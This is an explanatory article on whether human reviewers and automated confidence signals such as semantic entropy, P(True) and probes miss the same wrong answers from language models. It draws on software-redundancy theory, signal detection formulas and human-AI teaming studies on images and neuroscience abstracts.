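# Do people and automated confidence signals miss the same wrong answers from language models?

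## How to measure whether people and automated signals miss the same wrong answers

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions in fluent prose, but some of their answers are wrong. A person or an automated signal can catch a wrong answer before anyone relies on it. An automated signal is any number that a computer can calculate without knowing the right answer and that tends to be lower, or higher, when the answer is wrong. Using both checks helps most when each catches wrong answers that the other misses. If the person misses every wrong answer that the signal misses, having the person check adds work without catching any more errors. Few studies have collected human judgments and automated signals for the same answers, so much of what researchers believe about the overlap is inference.

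Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, what the protein STARD10 does. The model's first answer was that it inhibits two complexes in the mTOR pathway, but STARD10 carries lipids. When the question was repeated, the model gave other functions, involving the cell's skeleton, the recombination of chromosomes, and the breakdown of fats in the liver. The researchers' signal flagged the error because the answers varied so much. A biochemist, or anyone who looked the protein up, might also have caught the first answer. Someone who only read it would have seen a confident statement full of plausible technical terms, and might have missed the error. This is a guess, because the example doesn't include any reader's judgment of the answer.

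### What each automated signal assumes about errors

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Token probability combines these numbers over the tokens in the model's answer, usually with a correction for length. Using it as a confidence signal assumes that wrong answers are less probable than right ones. But the model splits probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", so a low number may reflect the choice of wording rather than doubt about the capital of France.

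A second approach is to ask the model whether its own answer is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models propose an answer, asked them whether it was true, and recorded the probability of the reply "True", which they called P(True). This measure helps only if it can distinguish a model's wrong answers from its right ones. It did so to a useful degree, and did better when the models were also shown several of their own alternative answers, but the models also tended to rate their own answers as plausible.

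Sampling consistency measures how far a model's answers agree when someone asks the same question many times. Semantic entropy is the best-known version. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, putting two answers in one group if each implied the other. They then computed how spread out the groups were. In its simpler form the formula is

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c),

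where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. Ten answers with one meaning give an entropy of 0, an even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30. The method assumes that an answer the model keeps repeating is right, so it is blind to a self-consistent error, a wrong answer that comes back in the same meaning every time. It can also raise the alarm for nothing. When LLaMA 2 correctly dated the launch of a British satellite service to 1998, some of the repeats gave the exact day, and the grouping step treated the year and the day as different meanings.

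A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict whether a model's answer is correct from the model's internal activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes the answer. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, used a small neural network that reads the activations at the last token. Training requires answers already marked right or wrong, and the probe works on new questions only if the pattern it learned also holds for them. If the people who mark the training answers cannot recognise a certain kind of error, the probe learns to treat such errors as correct and may miss the same kinds of errors they do.

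Since each signal produces a number, somebody must choose a threshold before it can flag anything. The usual score avoids that choice. AUROC, as Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, define it, is the probability that a random incorrect answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random correct one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Over 30 combinations of tasks and models from 2023, Farquhar and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning, and 0.687 for a probe. (Signal detection theory has a related measure, sensitivity or d′, the distance between a judge's average evidence for right and for wrong answers in units of its noise.)

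A signal is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence are right. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Kadavath and colleagues found that putting more worked examples in the prompt mainly improved the calibration of P(True), not its AUROC.

### Whose confidence, and which human task

All the signals above concern a model's confidence in its own answer. Developers also use one language model to grade another's answers, and this AI rater has its own level of confidence in its verdict. These two kinds of confidence are easy to confuse, but they can imply opposite things about whether an answer is right. For example, if a model is 95% confident in a wrong answer, its confidence signal misses the error, but a rater that is 95% confident the answer is wrong catches it.

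Human accuracy can also refer to two different things, how well people answer a question themselves and how well they judge a model's answer. Some studies measure the first. For example, *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared people and image-recognition networks that had sorted the same pictures into 16 categories, and counted how often both got the same picture wrong. A person's own mistake gives little evidence of whether they would accept a machine's mistake. Someone who mistakes a bear for a dog will still reject the answer "bicycle". People may also overlook a wrong answer while skimming, even when they know the right one.

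Other studies show people a model's answer and give them time and a search engine to judge it. Their errors are errors in checking, and indicate what a diligent reviewer would miss. Reading an answer without checking it is probably closer to everyday use. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) links the errors that readers miss to plausible language, mental shortcuts and the effort of verification. People who only read would probably miss more wrong answers than people who check, and different ones. For example, a search quickly exposes an invented date in a well-written sentence, but reading alone may not. The overlap between people's errors and a signal's errors in one of these tasks therefore does not carry over to another.

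Whether the person has seen the machine's verdict also matters. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2023) distinguishes using a statistical rule to combine separate human and machine verdicts from letting a person decide after seeing the machine's advice. Separate verdicts show what a combination could achieve. That potential depends partly on latent correlation, the correlation between the underlying strengths of evidence on which the person and the machine base their verdicts. A person who sees the machine's advice may still fall short of that potential by relying on the machine at the wrong times.

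### Counting joint misses

A miss is a wrong answer that a person or an automated signal accepts as right. A false alarm is a correct answer that either one flags as wrong. A joint miss is a wrong answer that both accept, and it is the error that should concern an organisation using both.

Take 100 wrong answers, of which people miss 40 and the signal misses 25. These two figures leave the number of joint misses open.

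| What happens to the 100 wrong answers | Unrelated misses | Complete overlap | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept (joint miss) | 10 | 25 | 0 |
| Only the person accepts | 30 | 15 | 40 |
| Only the signal accepts | 15 | 0 | 25 |
| Both flag | 45 | 60 | 35 |
| At least one flags | 90 | 75 | 100 |

If the misses are unrelated, people also miss 40% of the 25 wrong answers that the signal misses, so 10 get past both. If the misses overlap completely, all 25 get through, the same number as with the signal alone, so adding a person stops no additional wrong answers even though that person catches 60 of the 100. These figures assume a rule that stops an answer whenever either the person or the signal flags it, and that rule also stops some correct answers. If people flag 10% of correct answers and the signal flags 20%, unrelated false alarms would hold up 28% of the correct answers.

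The count also depends on knowing which answers are wrong. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) surveyed published work on automated confidence signals and found that automated judges now usually supply the labels, and that researchers rarely validate them against human judgement. If a judge marks a correct answer as wrong, a person and a signal that both rightly accept it will be counted as missing the same error.

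Behind the table lies a short formula. Some wrong answers fool many people and others fool few, so let a be the probability that a randomly chosen person misses a particular wrong answer, and b the probability that the signal misses it. If the two judge separately, the probability that both miss that answer is a × b. Averaging over all the wrong answers gives

joint miss rate = (average of a) × (average of b) + Cov(a, b).

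The covariance is positive when people and the signal tend to miss the same wrong answers, and negative when they tend to miss different ones. If the signal always gives the same number for the same answer, b is 0 or 1 for each answer, and the formula still holds.

Suppose half of the 100 wrong answers are hard to catch. People miss 70% of the hard ones and 10% of the easy ones, an average of 40%. The signal misses 45% and 5%, an average of 25%. If their misses are independent within each group, 31.5% of the hard answers and 0.5% of the easy ones get past both, or 16 of the 100 overall. Multiplying the averages gives only 10, and the covariance between the miss rates accounts for the other 6. Now suppose the signal instead misses 5% of the answers that are hard for people and 45% of those that are easy for them. Its average is still 25%, but the covariance becomes −6 percentage points and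 only 4 answers get past both.

### Where the formula comes from

Software engineers reached this result in the 1980s. They hoped to make critical programs safer by having separate teams write separate versions, which they expected would rarely fail together. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), a report for NASA, defines an input's difficulty as the proportion of programmers whose versions would fail on it. When two versions are drawn from the same population, a and b are the same number, and the covariance becomes the variance of difficulty across inputs. A variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which hardly ever happens. Versions written by independent teams therefore usually fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. One version's failure is evidence that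 the input is hard, so the other version is more likely to fail too.

Assuming that failures are independent can greatly underestimate how often they coincide. In a small invented example in Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), *Modelling software design diversity*, a single version fails on 0.58% of demands. Multiplying the failure rates suggests that two versions will fail together on about 0.003% of demands, but the correct figure is 0.37%, more than a hundred times as high. The same review describes a real experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. This overlap reduced the benefit of combining versions, but groups of three that decided by majority were still on average about ten times as reliable as single versions.

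Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, then let the teams use different methods. What is hard under one method may be easy under another, so the variance is replaced by the covariance between difficulty under the two methods, which can be negative.

The closest precedent for comparing people with automated signals is an experiment on finding software faults. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) analysed the work of 27 students who read the code of simulated railway signalling programs and 36 who tested the same programs by running them. Each of the two programs contained eight planted faults. In one program, readers missed 41% of the faults on average and testers 47%, and the covariance between their miss rates across faults was practically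 zero (+0.004). In the other, the averages were 44% and 49%, and the covariance was −0.038. One reader plus one tester would miss 17.9% of that program's faults, compared with 21.7% if their misses were unrelated and 25.3% for two readers. The pair would do better because readers and testers tended to miss different faults. For example, 15% of the readers missed one of the faults, compared with 94% of the testers. The figures do not transfer to language models, because each program had only eight faults and people carried out both methods, but the experiment does show that negative covariance can occur in practice.

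The covariance between people's misses and automated signals' misses could be positive or negative. An obscure subject may push it up, because the reader has nothing to compare the answer against while the model repeats something false that it learned in training. A popular misconception that has reached both the reader and the model may do the same. Differences in the information available to each push the covariance down. Semantic entropy draws on what the model would have written on another try, which no reader of a single answer can see, and the reader may know things that the model does not.

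AI raters seem to have more trouble with items that people also find difficult. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) compared several AI raters with the consensus of human annotators. GPT-5.2 disagreed with the consensus on 3 of the 79 items the annotators were confident about, and on 6 of the 21 they were unsure about. But the annotators also supplied the answer key, so the comparison cannot identify wrong verdicts that people and raters share.

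### Why only the wrong answers should count

Studies that compare two judges often report how often they agree over all items. High accuracy alone makes that figure high, whether or not the judges make the same errors. Athreya and Malladi (2026) calculate in *More Accurate, Less Human* that two judges who are each 95% accurate agree on 90.5% of items if their errors are unrelated. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) points out that they agree on at least 90% even if their errors never coincide.

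Geirhos and colleagues correct for this with error consistency, or kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Athreya and Malladi show that kappa is a rescaled covariance, closely related to the one in the formula above. It suits comparisons in which people and machines answer the same questions. It is flawed for comparing judges of a model's answers because it mixes misses with false alarms.

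Counting errors over correct and wrong answers together can make unrelated misses look like a shared weakness. Suppose 900 correct answers are added to the 100 wrong ones in the table, and each judge flags 2% of them. The misses are unrelated among the wrong answers, and the false alarms are unrelated among the correct ones. The person then errs on 58 of the 1,000 answers and the signal on 43. If those errors were unrelated over the whole set, about 2.5 would coincide. Instead about 10 do, nearly all of them the 10 joint misses in the table's first column. That is four times the expected overlap, although there is no excess among the wrong answers. The apparent excess arises because both judges make most of their mistakes on wrong answers, and only a count restricted to those answers avoids it.

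AUROC cannot replace that count either, because it can be the same whether the person and the signal miss the same wrong answers or different ones. Suppose each ranks 90 of 100 wrong answers as more suspicious than every correct answer, and the other 10 as less suspicious than every correct answer. Both then have an AUROC of 0.9. If both rank the same 10 at the bottom, catching any of those 10 requires a threshold that also flags every correct answer. If the two sets of 10 don't overlap, flagging the 90 that each ranks highest catches all 100 wrong answers with no false alarms.

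## When two imperfect judges beat the better one: people and image classifiers

How much a second judge adds depends on how good each judge is and how closely their evidence is related. For people and machines, the most detailed measurements of both factors come from studies of image classification, not of language models' answers. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had people and neural networks name the object in the same distorted photographs. Neither side saw the other's answers, which were then combined statistically.

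### The picture experiment

The researchers took 1,200 photographs, 75 from each of 16 categories such as bear, oven and bicycle, and distorted each one at four levels of noise to make 4,800 images. The 145 participants each sorted 200 images into the categories and rated their confidence in every choice as low, medium or high, so each image received at least six human verdicts. Five well-known image-recognition networks sorted the same images and gave a probability to each category. The researchers retrained each network on distorted pictures for different lengths of time, which produced 20 versions of varying accuracy. Some of these versions did better than people on the noisiest images.

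Some images were hard for people but not for the networks, and others were the reverse. On some images, all six participants had low confidence and at most one was right, while at least four of the five networks were right. On others, all six participants were right with high confidence, while at most one network was right. The researchers picked these images as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common such cases are.

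In this experiment, people and networks separately answered the same question about each image, and nobody checked a machine's answer. The numbers below therefore describe judgments of images. The mathematics also applies to people and automated signals judging a language model's answers, but the measured correlations don't.

### How the model combines a person and a network

The researchers' model assumes that, for each image, the person and the network each have an unobserved score for each of the 16 categories. The score for the true category comes from a bell curve with a higher mean than the curve for the other 15. A judge is better when the gap between the two means is wider relative to the spread of the curves.

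The person's score and the network's score for the same category are correlated, and the latent correlation, written ρ, measures how strongly. ρ is higher when the same picture tends to push both scores away from their averages in the same direction, for example by making a bear look like a dog to both judges. Two judges who are usually right will agree often, but that agreement doesn't raise ρ, because the model has separate means for true and false categories.

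The model then links these hidden scores to what networks and people report. It can recover a network's scores because the network reports a probability for every category, but a person reports only one category and one confidence rating. The model assumes that people usually name the category with their highest score, with some random slips, and that the rating roughly indicates which of three ranges their confidence falls in.

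The model then uses training images with known categories to estimate the gap between the means, the amount of noise in people's replies, and ρ. For a new image, it calculates how likely the network's probabilities and the person's reply would be if each category in turn were the true one, then uses Bayes' rule to find the probability of each category. Suppose a network gives 50% to bear and 45% to dog, and the person replies "dog" with high confidence. The combined prediction will probably be dog. If the person's confidence is low, or if ρ is high enough that the reply adds little information to the network's scores, the prediction may be bear.

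Using confidence made the pairs more accurate. At the highest noise level, pairs of one person and one network were right on 74.8% of new images when the model used both sides' confidence and corrected for each side's habitual mistakes with particular categories. Accuracy fell to 70.1% without the network's confidence but only to 73.8% without the person's, perhaps because a three-step rating of one category carries less information than 16 probabilities. With neither side's confidence and no correction for habitual mistakes, accuracy was 63.6%.

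### People and networks overlapped less than two people or two networks

The estimated latent correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two different networks. These figures are for the lowest noise level and networks that had made one training pass over distorted images. The pattern was the same when the researchers reduced the networks' confidence to a few levels, like the human ratings, so the networks' finer scale does not explain it.

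Complementarity usually means that a person and a machine together are more accurate than either alone. Steyvers and colleagues set a higher bar, requiring the mixed pair to be more accurate than two people combined and two networks combined. This is a sensible test for deciding whom to add, because a second opinion of any kind usually helps a little. Adding a person to one network might improve accuracy, but less than adding another network would.

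Across 320 comparisons, mixed pairs passed this test only when people and networks were about equally accurate. The accuracy of AlexNet, one of the five networks, was so low that a person paired with it did not always beat two people. But when accuracies were close, a network that was less accurate than a person could be a better partner for that person than a second person, and adding a person could still improve the results of networks that were more accurate than people.

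### Deriving the combined sensitivity

Signal detection theory explains the band, and it applies to judging whether an answer is right or wrong. Suppose each judge gives every answer a suspicion score. The scores average 0 for correct answers, and for wrong answers they average d_H for the person and d_M for the machine. Each judge's scores have a standard deviation of 1 among correct answers and among wrong ones, so d_H and d_M are the two judges' sensitivities (d′). The correlation between the two judges' scores is ρ within each group of answers.

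A combination adds up the two levels of suspicion with weights w_H and w_M. Its average for wrong answers exceeds its average for correct ones by

w_H·d_H + w_M·d_M,

and its variance is

w_H² + w_M² + 2ρ·w_H·w_M.

The combined sensitivity is the first expression divided by the square root of the second. It is greatest when w_H is proportional to d_H − ρ·d_M and w_M to d_M − ρ·d_H. Putting these weights in gives

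d² = (d_H² + d_M² − 2ρ·d_H·d_M) / (1 − ρ²).

Steyvers and colleagues derive the same expression for a person and a classifier choosing together among 16 categories, but replace d′ with each judge's average score for the true category divided by the spread of those scores. The pair's accuracy is then the chance that the true category has the highest combined score.

The table compares a person with d_H = 1.0, a machine with d_M = 1.5, and combinations of the two. Each uses a threshold halfway between its averages for correct and wrong answers, so the percentage of wrong answers it misses equals the percentage of correct answers it wrongly flags. Alone, the person misses 30.9% of wrong answers and the machine misses 22.7%. The weights in each row add up to 1.

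| Latent correlation | Weight on the person | Weight on the machine | Combined d′ | Misses per 100 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.80 | 18.4 |
| 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.59 | 21.3 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 1 | 1.50 | 22.7 |
| 0.9 | −1.40 | 2.40 | 1.70 | 19.7 |

At a correlation of 0.67 the person adds nothing, even though a sensitivity of 1.0 is well above guessing. Everything useful in the person's suspicion is already present in the machine's. Rearranging the formula makes this easier to see:

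d² = d_M² + (d_H − ρ·d_M)² / (1 − ρ²).

The last term is what the person contributes. It is a square, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when the correlation ρ equals d_H/d_M, which is 0.67 here. When ρ is close to 0.67, the person adds very little.

The same formula gives the range of machine d′ that meets the stricter standard for complementarity, in which a mixed pair beats both two people and two machines. The researchers' theoretical predictions used correlations of 0.33 for a person and a machine, 0.62 for two people and 0.71 for two machines. At those correlations, the machine's d′ must be between about 0.8 and 1.4 times the person's. The pair in the second row of the table falls just short, with a d′ of 1.59 compared with 1.62 for two machines that each have a d′ of 1.5. If the person's and the machine's scores were uncorrelated, the mixed pair would meet the standard with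 a machine d′ anywhere from about half to 2.4 times the person's.

### Why a very high correlation seems to help

In the table's last row, the correlation is higher, yet the combination improves. The weight on the person is now negative, so the more suspicious the person is, the less suspicious the combination becomes. At a correlation of 0.9, most of the random variation in the machine's suspicion also appears in the person's. The person's suspicion depends less on whether the answer is wrong, so it mainly measures this shared noise, and subtracting some of it from the machine's suspicion leaves a cleaner signal.

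Physicists see the same effect when they combine two measurements of one quantity. Lista (2016) explains in *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* that the less precise measurement gets zero weight when the correlation equals the ratio of the smaller uncertainty to the larger, and negative weight when the correlation is higher. The result then depends strongly on the exact correlation, so physicists must know it accurately to avoid overstating their precision.

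A small error in the estimated correlation can make the combination worse than the machine alone. In the example above, suppose an organisation believes the correlation is 0.9 and uses the weights in the last row, which subtract the reviewer's suspicion. If the true correlation is 0.8, the combined d′ is 1.44, compared with 1.50 for the machine alone. The best possible weights would have given 1.54.

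Estimating the correlation precisely requires many answers that both judges have assessed and that are known to be right or wrong. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of work on combining forecasts, warns that estimates of how forecast errors vary together can be quite unstable when the errors are highly correlated. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) adds that weights estimated from a limited record introduce further error into the combined forecast. Managers would also face a problem with incentives, because a reviewer who learned that raising a doubt made the organisation more likely to release an answer would have good reason to stop raising doubts.

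Underestimating the correlation also reduces accuracy. If the correlation is 0.67 but the two judges are weighted as if they were independent, the combined d′ is 1.42, again below the machine alone. People make the same mistake intuitively when they treat overlapping evidence as independent. At a correlation of 0.33, assuming independence hardly matters, since the combined d′ is 1.58 instead of 1.59. A sensible policy is to estimate the weights but never let one fall below zero. This gives up the gains at very high correlations, where they are hardest to achieve, and keeps the rest. Logistic regression, which researchers have used to combine neuroscientists' and language models' confidence, can learn the weights from past verdicts.

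### Simple rules that use only the two verdicts

Many organisations combine yes-or-no flags rather than levels of suspicion. They stop an answer if either the person or the machine flags it, or only if both do. Medicine has the same two rules for pairs of diagnostic tests, and *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* gives their usual names, "believe the positive" and "believe the negative".

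Some limits hold whatever the correlation. Flagging an answer when either judge flags it reduces misses and raises the false alarm rate to no more than the sum of the two judges' rates, as *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* notes. Flagging only when both do reduces false alarms and increases misses. The fair way to judge either tradeoff is to compare it with the machine alone at a different threshold, because the machine would also catch more wrong answers if it were set to flag more.

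The next table shows that comparison for the same person and machine at a latent correlation of 0.33. Under the simple rules, both keep their halfway thresholds. The rows below each rule show the machine alone and the best weighted combination, with thresholds set to produce the same number of false alarms as that rule.

| Way of deciding | Misses per 100 wrong answers | False alarms per 100 correct answers |
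|---|---|---|
| Flag if either flags | 10.7 | 42.8 |
| Machine alone, more suspicious | 9.4 | 42.8 |
| Best weighted combination | 7.9 | 42.8 |
| Flag only if both flag | 42.8 | 10.7 |
| Machine alone, less suspicious | 39.8 | 10.7 |
| Best weighted combination | 36.2 | 10.7 |

Here, adding a person through the either-flags rule is worse than leaving the person out and lowering the machine's threshold. The rule cuts misses from the machine's original 22.7 to 10.7, but lowering the threshold would have cut them to 9.4 with no more false alarms than the rule produces. An organisation that looked only at the rule's drop in misses would overrate the reviewer. The weighted combination does benefit from adding the person, because it uses each judge's level of confidence, while the simple rules treat a faint doubt and near certainty alike.

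Some of this loss comes from the correlation. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same mechanism in medical testing, where the second of two positively correlated tests catches a smaller share of the cases the first missed than of all cases. In the example, the person catches 69% of all wrong answers but only 53% of those the machine misses. If the person's judgments were unrelated to the machine's, both figures would be 69%, and the either-flags rule would be slightly better than the machine alone, with 7.0 misses against 7.9 at the same number of false alarms. The best combination would still do much better, with 4.3 misses.

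Different thresholds for the two judges would change these figures, and so would evidence that doesn't follow a bell curve. The second possibility matters for language models because a signal can give some wrong answers the same score as the most reliable correct ones, and then no usable threshold will catch them. Sampling consistency scores self-consistent errors this way. For these errors, a person who can stop an answer is more useful than they would be if the evidence followed a bell curve, provided that they recognise the errors.

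### A less accurate partner can be the better one

A judge's confidence can matter more than its accuracy. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, reanalysed the picture data as 4,000 pairs of one person and one network. For each image, they took the verdict of the judge whose stated confidence had gone with higher accuracy on its other verdicts. They studied how well each judge's confidence separated its own right answers from its wrong ones, which is called metacognitive sensitivity. Its AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

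Suppose a person is right 75% of the time and equally confident about everything. By their formula, pairing this person with a network that is also right 75% of the time, but whose confidence has an AUROC of only 0.6, raises accuracy to 77.7%. Pairing the person with a network that is right just 70% of the time, but whose confidence has an AUROC of 0.8, raises it to 81.6%. The second network is wrong more often, but its low confidence is a better sign of when to use the person's answer.

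The example assumes that the person's chance of being right doesn't depend on the network's confidence. If people also do badly on the images where the network has low confidence, handing those images to people helps less. Still, the accuracies predicted by the full formula, in which people's confidence varies, had a correlation of 0.92 with the accuracies of the real pairs. This is only moderate evidence that the assumption is harmless, because a high correlation is easier to get when the pairs' accuracies differ widely.

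### Why good confidence is not enough

Suppose a person and a machine each give well-calibrated probabilities that an answer is wrong. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) proves that no sensible rule for combining the two probabilities, such as averaging them, is safe to use everywhere.

Their theorem concerns yes-or-no questions and two or more judges with calibrated probabilities. A rule turns the judges' probabilities into a verdict, and always gives the same verdict for the same probabilities. They call a rule reliable if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate judge in every possible situation. They prove that every reliable rule follows one fixed judge's verdict whenever no judge is completely certain. (If that judge gives exactly 50%, the rule must always choose the same side.) So any rule that really combines the judges will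 be less accurate than every one of them in some situations.

A small example built by their method shows how this happens. For each of 34 answers, the table gives the probability that it is wrong, as judged by the person and by the machine. For half the answers in each row, the person gives the first probability and the machine the second, and for the other half the two are swapped.

| One judge's probability | The other's | Number of answers | Truth |
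|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 6 | all correct |
| 80% | 100% | 24 | all wrong |
| 40% | 100% | 4 | all wrong |

Both judges are calibrated. Each gives 15 answers an 80% chance of being wrong, and 12 of them are wrong. Each gives 5 answers a 40% chance, and 2 of them are wrong. Each judge alone is right on 29 of the 34 answers. Averaging their probabilities labels every answer "wrong", including the six correct ones, so it is right on only 28. Following the more confident judge gives the same result.

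The problem is in the first row. An 80% from one judge is accurate on average, but not among the answers to which the other judge gives 40%. Calibration describes each judge's probabilities separately, so it doesn't determine how likely an answer is to be correct given a particular pair of probabilities. Someone who had seen enough examples of the two judges together would know that 80% and 40% here means a correct answer. They would get all 34 right using the same two judges that, as a pair, had done worse than either one alone.

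Peng and colleagues identify two kinds of extra knowledge behind methods that combine judges successfully. The first is that the judges are independent, as in the classic result that a majority of independent voters, each more often right than wrong, is more accurate than a single voter. The second is how the judges behave together, learned from cases with known answers. The model in the picture experiment used the second kind, learning the judges' correlation and habitual mistakes from labelled images. Its success therefore does not conflict with the theorem, which in any case covers only two possible verdicts.

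If a calibrated judge gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, it is right even when other judges disagree. It is therefore safe to follow one judge except where another is certain, and the researchers give the example of automated line calls in tennis. A probability of 99% isn't enough, since the cases where the other judge disagrees might be exactly the 1% that are wrong. This exception rarely applies to language models because few reviewers or signals can justify complete certainty, though a reviewer who finds the correct date in a reliable archive comes close.

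The theorem describes the worst case, so averaging can still be a good idea on ordinary questions. It applies to the number of right verdicts, not to every measure of success. If the goal is to give probabilities with a small squared error, averaging is never worse than the worst judge. For an organisation that adds people to a signal, the theorem means that good confidence scores from both cannot replace a test of the two together on answers known to be right or wrong.

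Steyvers and Kumar suggest comparing the decisions people make after seeing a machine's advice with a statistical combination of verdicts that the person and the machine reach separately. The comparison can help explain why people with advice fail to beat the better judge alone. If the combination also fails, neither set of verdicts added much to the other. If it succeeds, the people are relying on the machine at the wrong times.

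### Is there a correlation above which nothing helps?

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, make the stronger claim that once the correlation between a person's errors and a machine's reaches a critical value, no rule based on their answers and confidence can beat the better of the two. For equally good judges whose accuracy is not far above guessing, they put the critical value at roughly the accuracy itself. If two judges were each right 55% of the time and their error correlation were above about 0.55, no such rule could do better than either judge alone.

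The combined-sensitivity formula contradicts this. For two equally good judges it reduces to

d = d_H × √(2/(1 + ρ)),

which is greater than d_H at any latent correlation below 1. At 0.95 the gain in sensitivity is 1.3%. Guo and colleagues measure correlation differently, by scoring each verdict as right or wrong, so the two figures need translating. For judges who are right 55% of the time, a latent correlation of 0.95 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.80. That is well above 0.55, and also above the 0.67 that their more detailed formula gives. The best combination nonetheless raises accuracy from 55.00% to 55.06%. It needs nothing that their definition rules out, since it simply follows the more confident judge whenever the two disagree.

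The gain is too small to justify hiring a reviewer, but an impossibility theorem has to rule out small gains too. The paper's proof outline seems to go wrong at the step that locates the threshold. Combining equal judges stops helping when the more confident judge in a disagreement is right only half the time, and by the paper's own argument that happens only as the correlation approaches 1. The detailed formula also gives critical correlations above 1, which are impossible, for equal judges who are right more than about 62% of the time.

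Guo and colleagues use the same image data to support the threshold. Pairs below it gained 4.2% on average from combining, while pairs above it gained 0.3%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A gain that shrinks gradually as errors overlap more would produce the same pattern, so the result doesn't favour a cut-off over a gradual decline.

When two judges are equally good, the gain from combining them shrinks gradually as their evidence becomes more correlated. The formula gives a gain in sensitivity of 41% when their evidence is unrelated, 20% at a latent correlation of 0.4 and 8% at 0.7. *Bayesian Classifier Fusion with an Explicit Model of Correlation* (2021) uses a different statistical model and similarly concludes that combining classifiers should reduce uncertainty less the more correlated they are, and not at all when the correlation is 1.

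## Neuroscientists and language models predicting study results

The picture experiment used image classifiers. The closest equivalent for language models is *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which combined neuroscientists' judgments with models' token probabilities. The neuroscientists and the models each had to tell the real summary of a study from a version with altered results. The two groups tended to find different cases hard, and adding a neuroscientist improved every team of models.

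### The task

The cases come from BrainBench, a test introduced in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024). Each case pairs an abstract published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 with a copy that has the same background and methods but different results. The change might reverse an effect or swap the roles of two brain regions, but the altered abstract still had to make sense. Neuroscientists wrote 200 of the altered versions, and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, wrote another 100. Yáñez and colleagues used the 100 cases that GPT-4 altered.

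The 171 experts ranged from students to faculty and averaged ten years' experience in neuroscience. Each saw three of the GPT-4 cases, chose the abstract they believed was real, and rated their confidence on a slider from 1 to 100. The researchers dropped answers from experts who recognised the study or replied within five seconds. This left 503 evaluations, with two to nine per case.

The models were three sizes of Llama 2 chat. They didn't write anything. The researchers fed each model the two abstracts separately and calculated the perplexity of each, a measure of how surprising a text is to the model:

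perplexity = exp(−(1/t) Σ ln p(xᵢ)),

where t is the number of tokens and p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2, and if every token had a probability of one quarter, it would be 4. The abstract with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice, and the gap between the two perplexities is its confidence. With perplexities of 1.46 and 2.17, for example, the model chooses the first abstract with a confidence of 0.71. This is token probability applied to text that somebody else wrote, not to the model's own answer.

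On the 200 cases written by neuroscientists, the 15 models that Luo and colleagues tested were right 81.4% of the time on average, while the experts were right 63.4% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Even when experts' self-rated expertise on a case was in the top fifth, they were right only 66.2% of the time. The experts found the GPT-4 cases easier and got about 70% of them right, and the three Llama models did only slightly better.

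Both the neuroscientists and the language models were right more often when they were more confident. On the GPT-4 cases, Yáñez and colleagues found that experts were right 63.2% of the time when their confidence was in the bottom third of the slider, 66.5% in the middle third and 81.9% in the top third. This shows only that confidence helps to separate right choices from wrong ones, though the researchers call it calibration.

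### Which cases were hard

The researchers ranked the cases by difficulty for each model and for the experts. A case is easy for a model if the altered abstract has a much higher perplexity than the real one, and hard if its perplexity is only slightly higher or is lower. A case is easier for the experts if a larger share of them chose the real abstract. The researchers then measured how similar two rankings were using a Spearman correlation, which ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

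On cases written by GPT-4, Luo and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.83 between two models and 0.27 between a model and the experts. On cases written by neuroscientists, the averages were 0.75 and 0.15. These figures cover all 15 models, not just the three in the teaming study. With pictures, too, two networks had more in common with each other than with a person.

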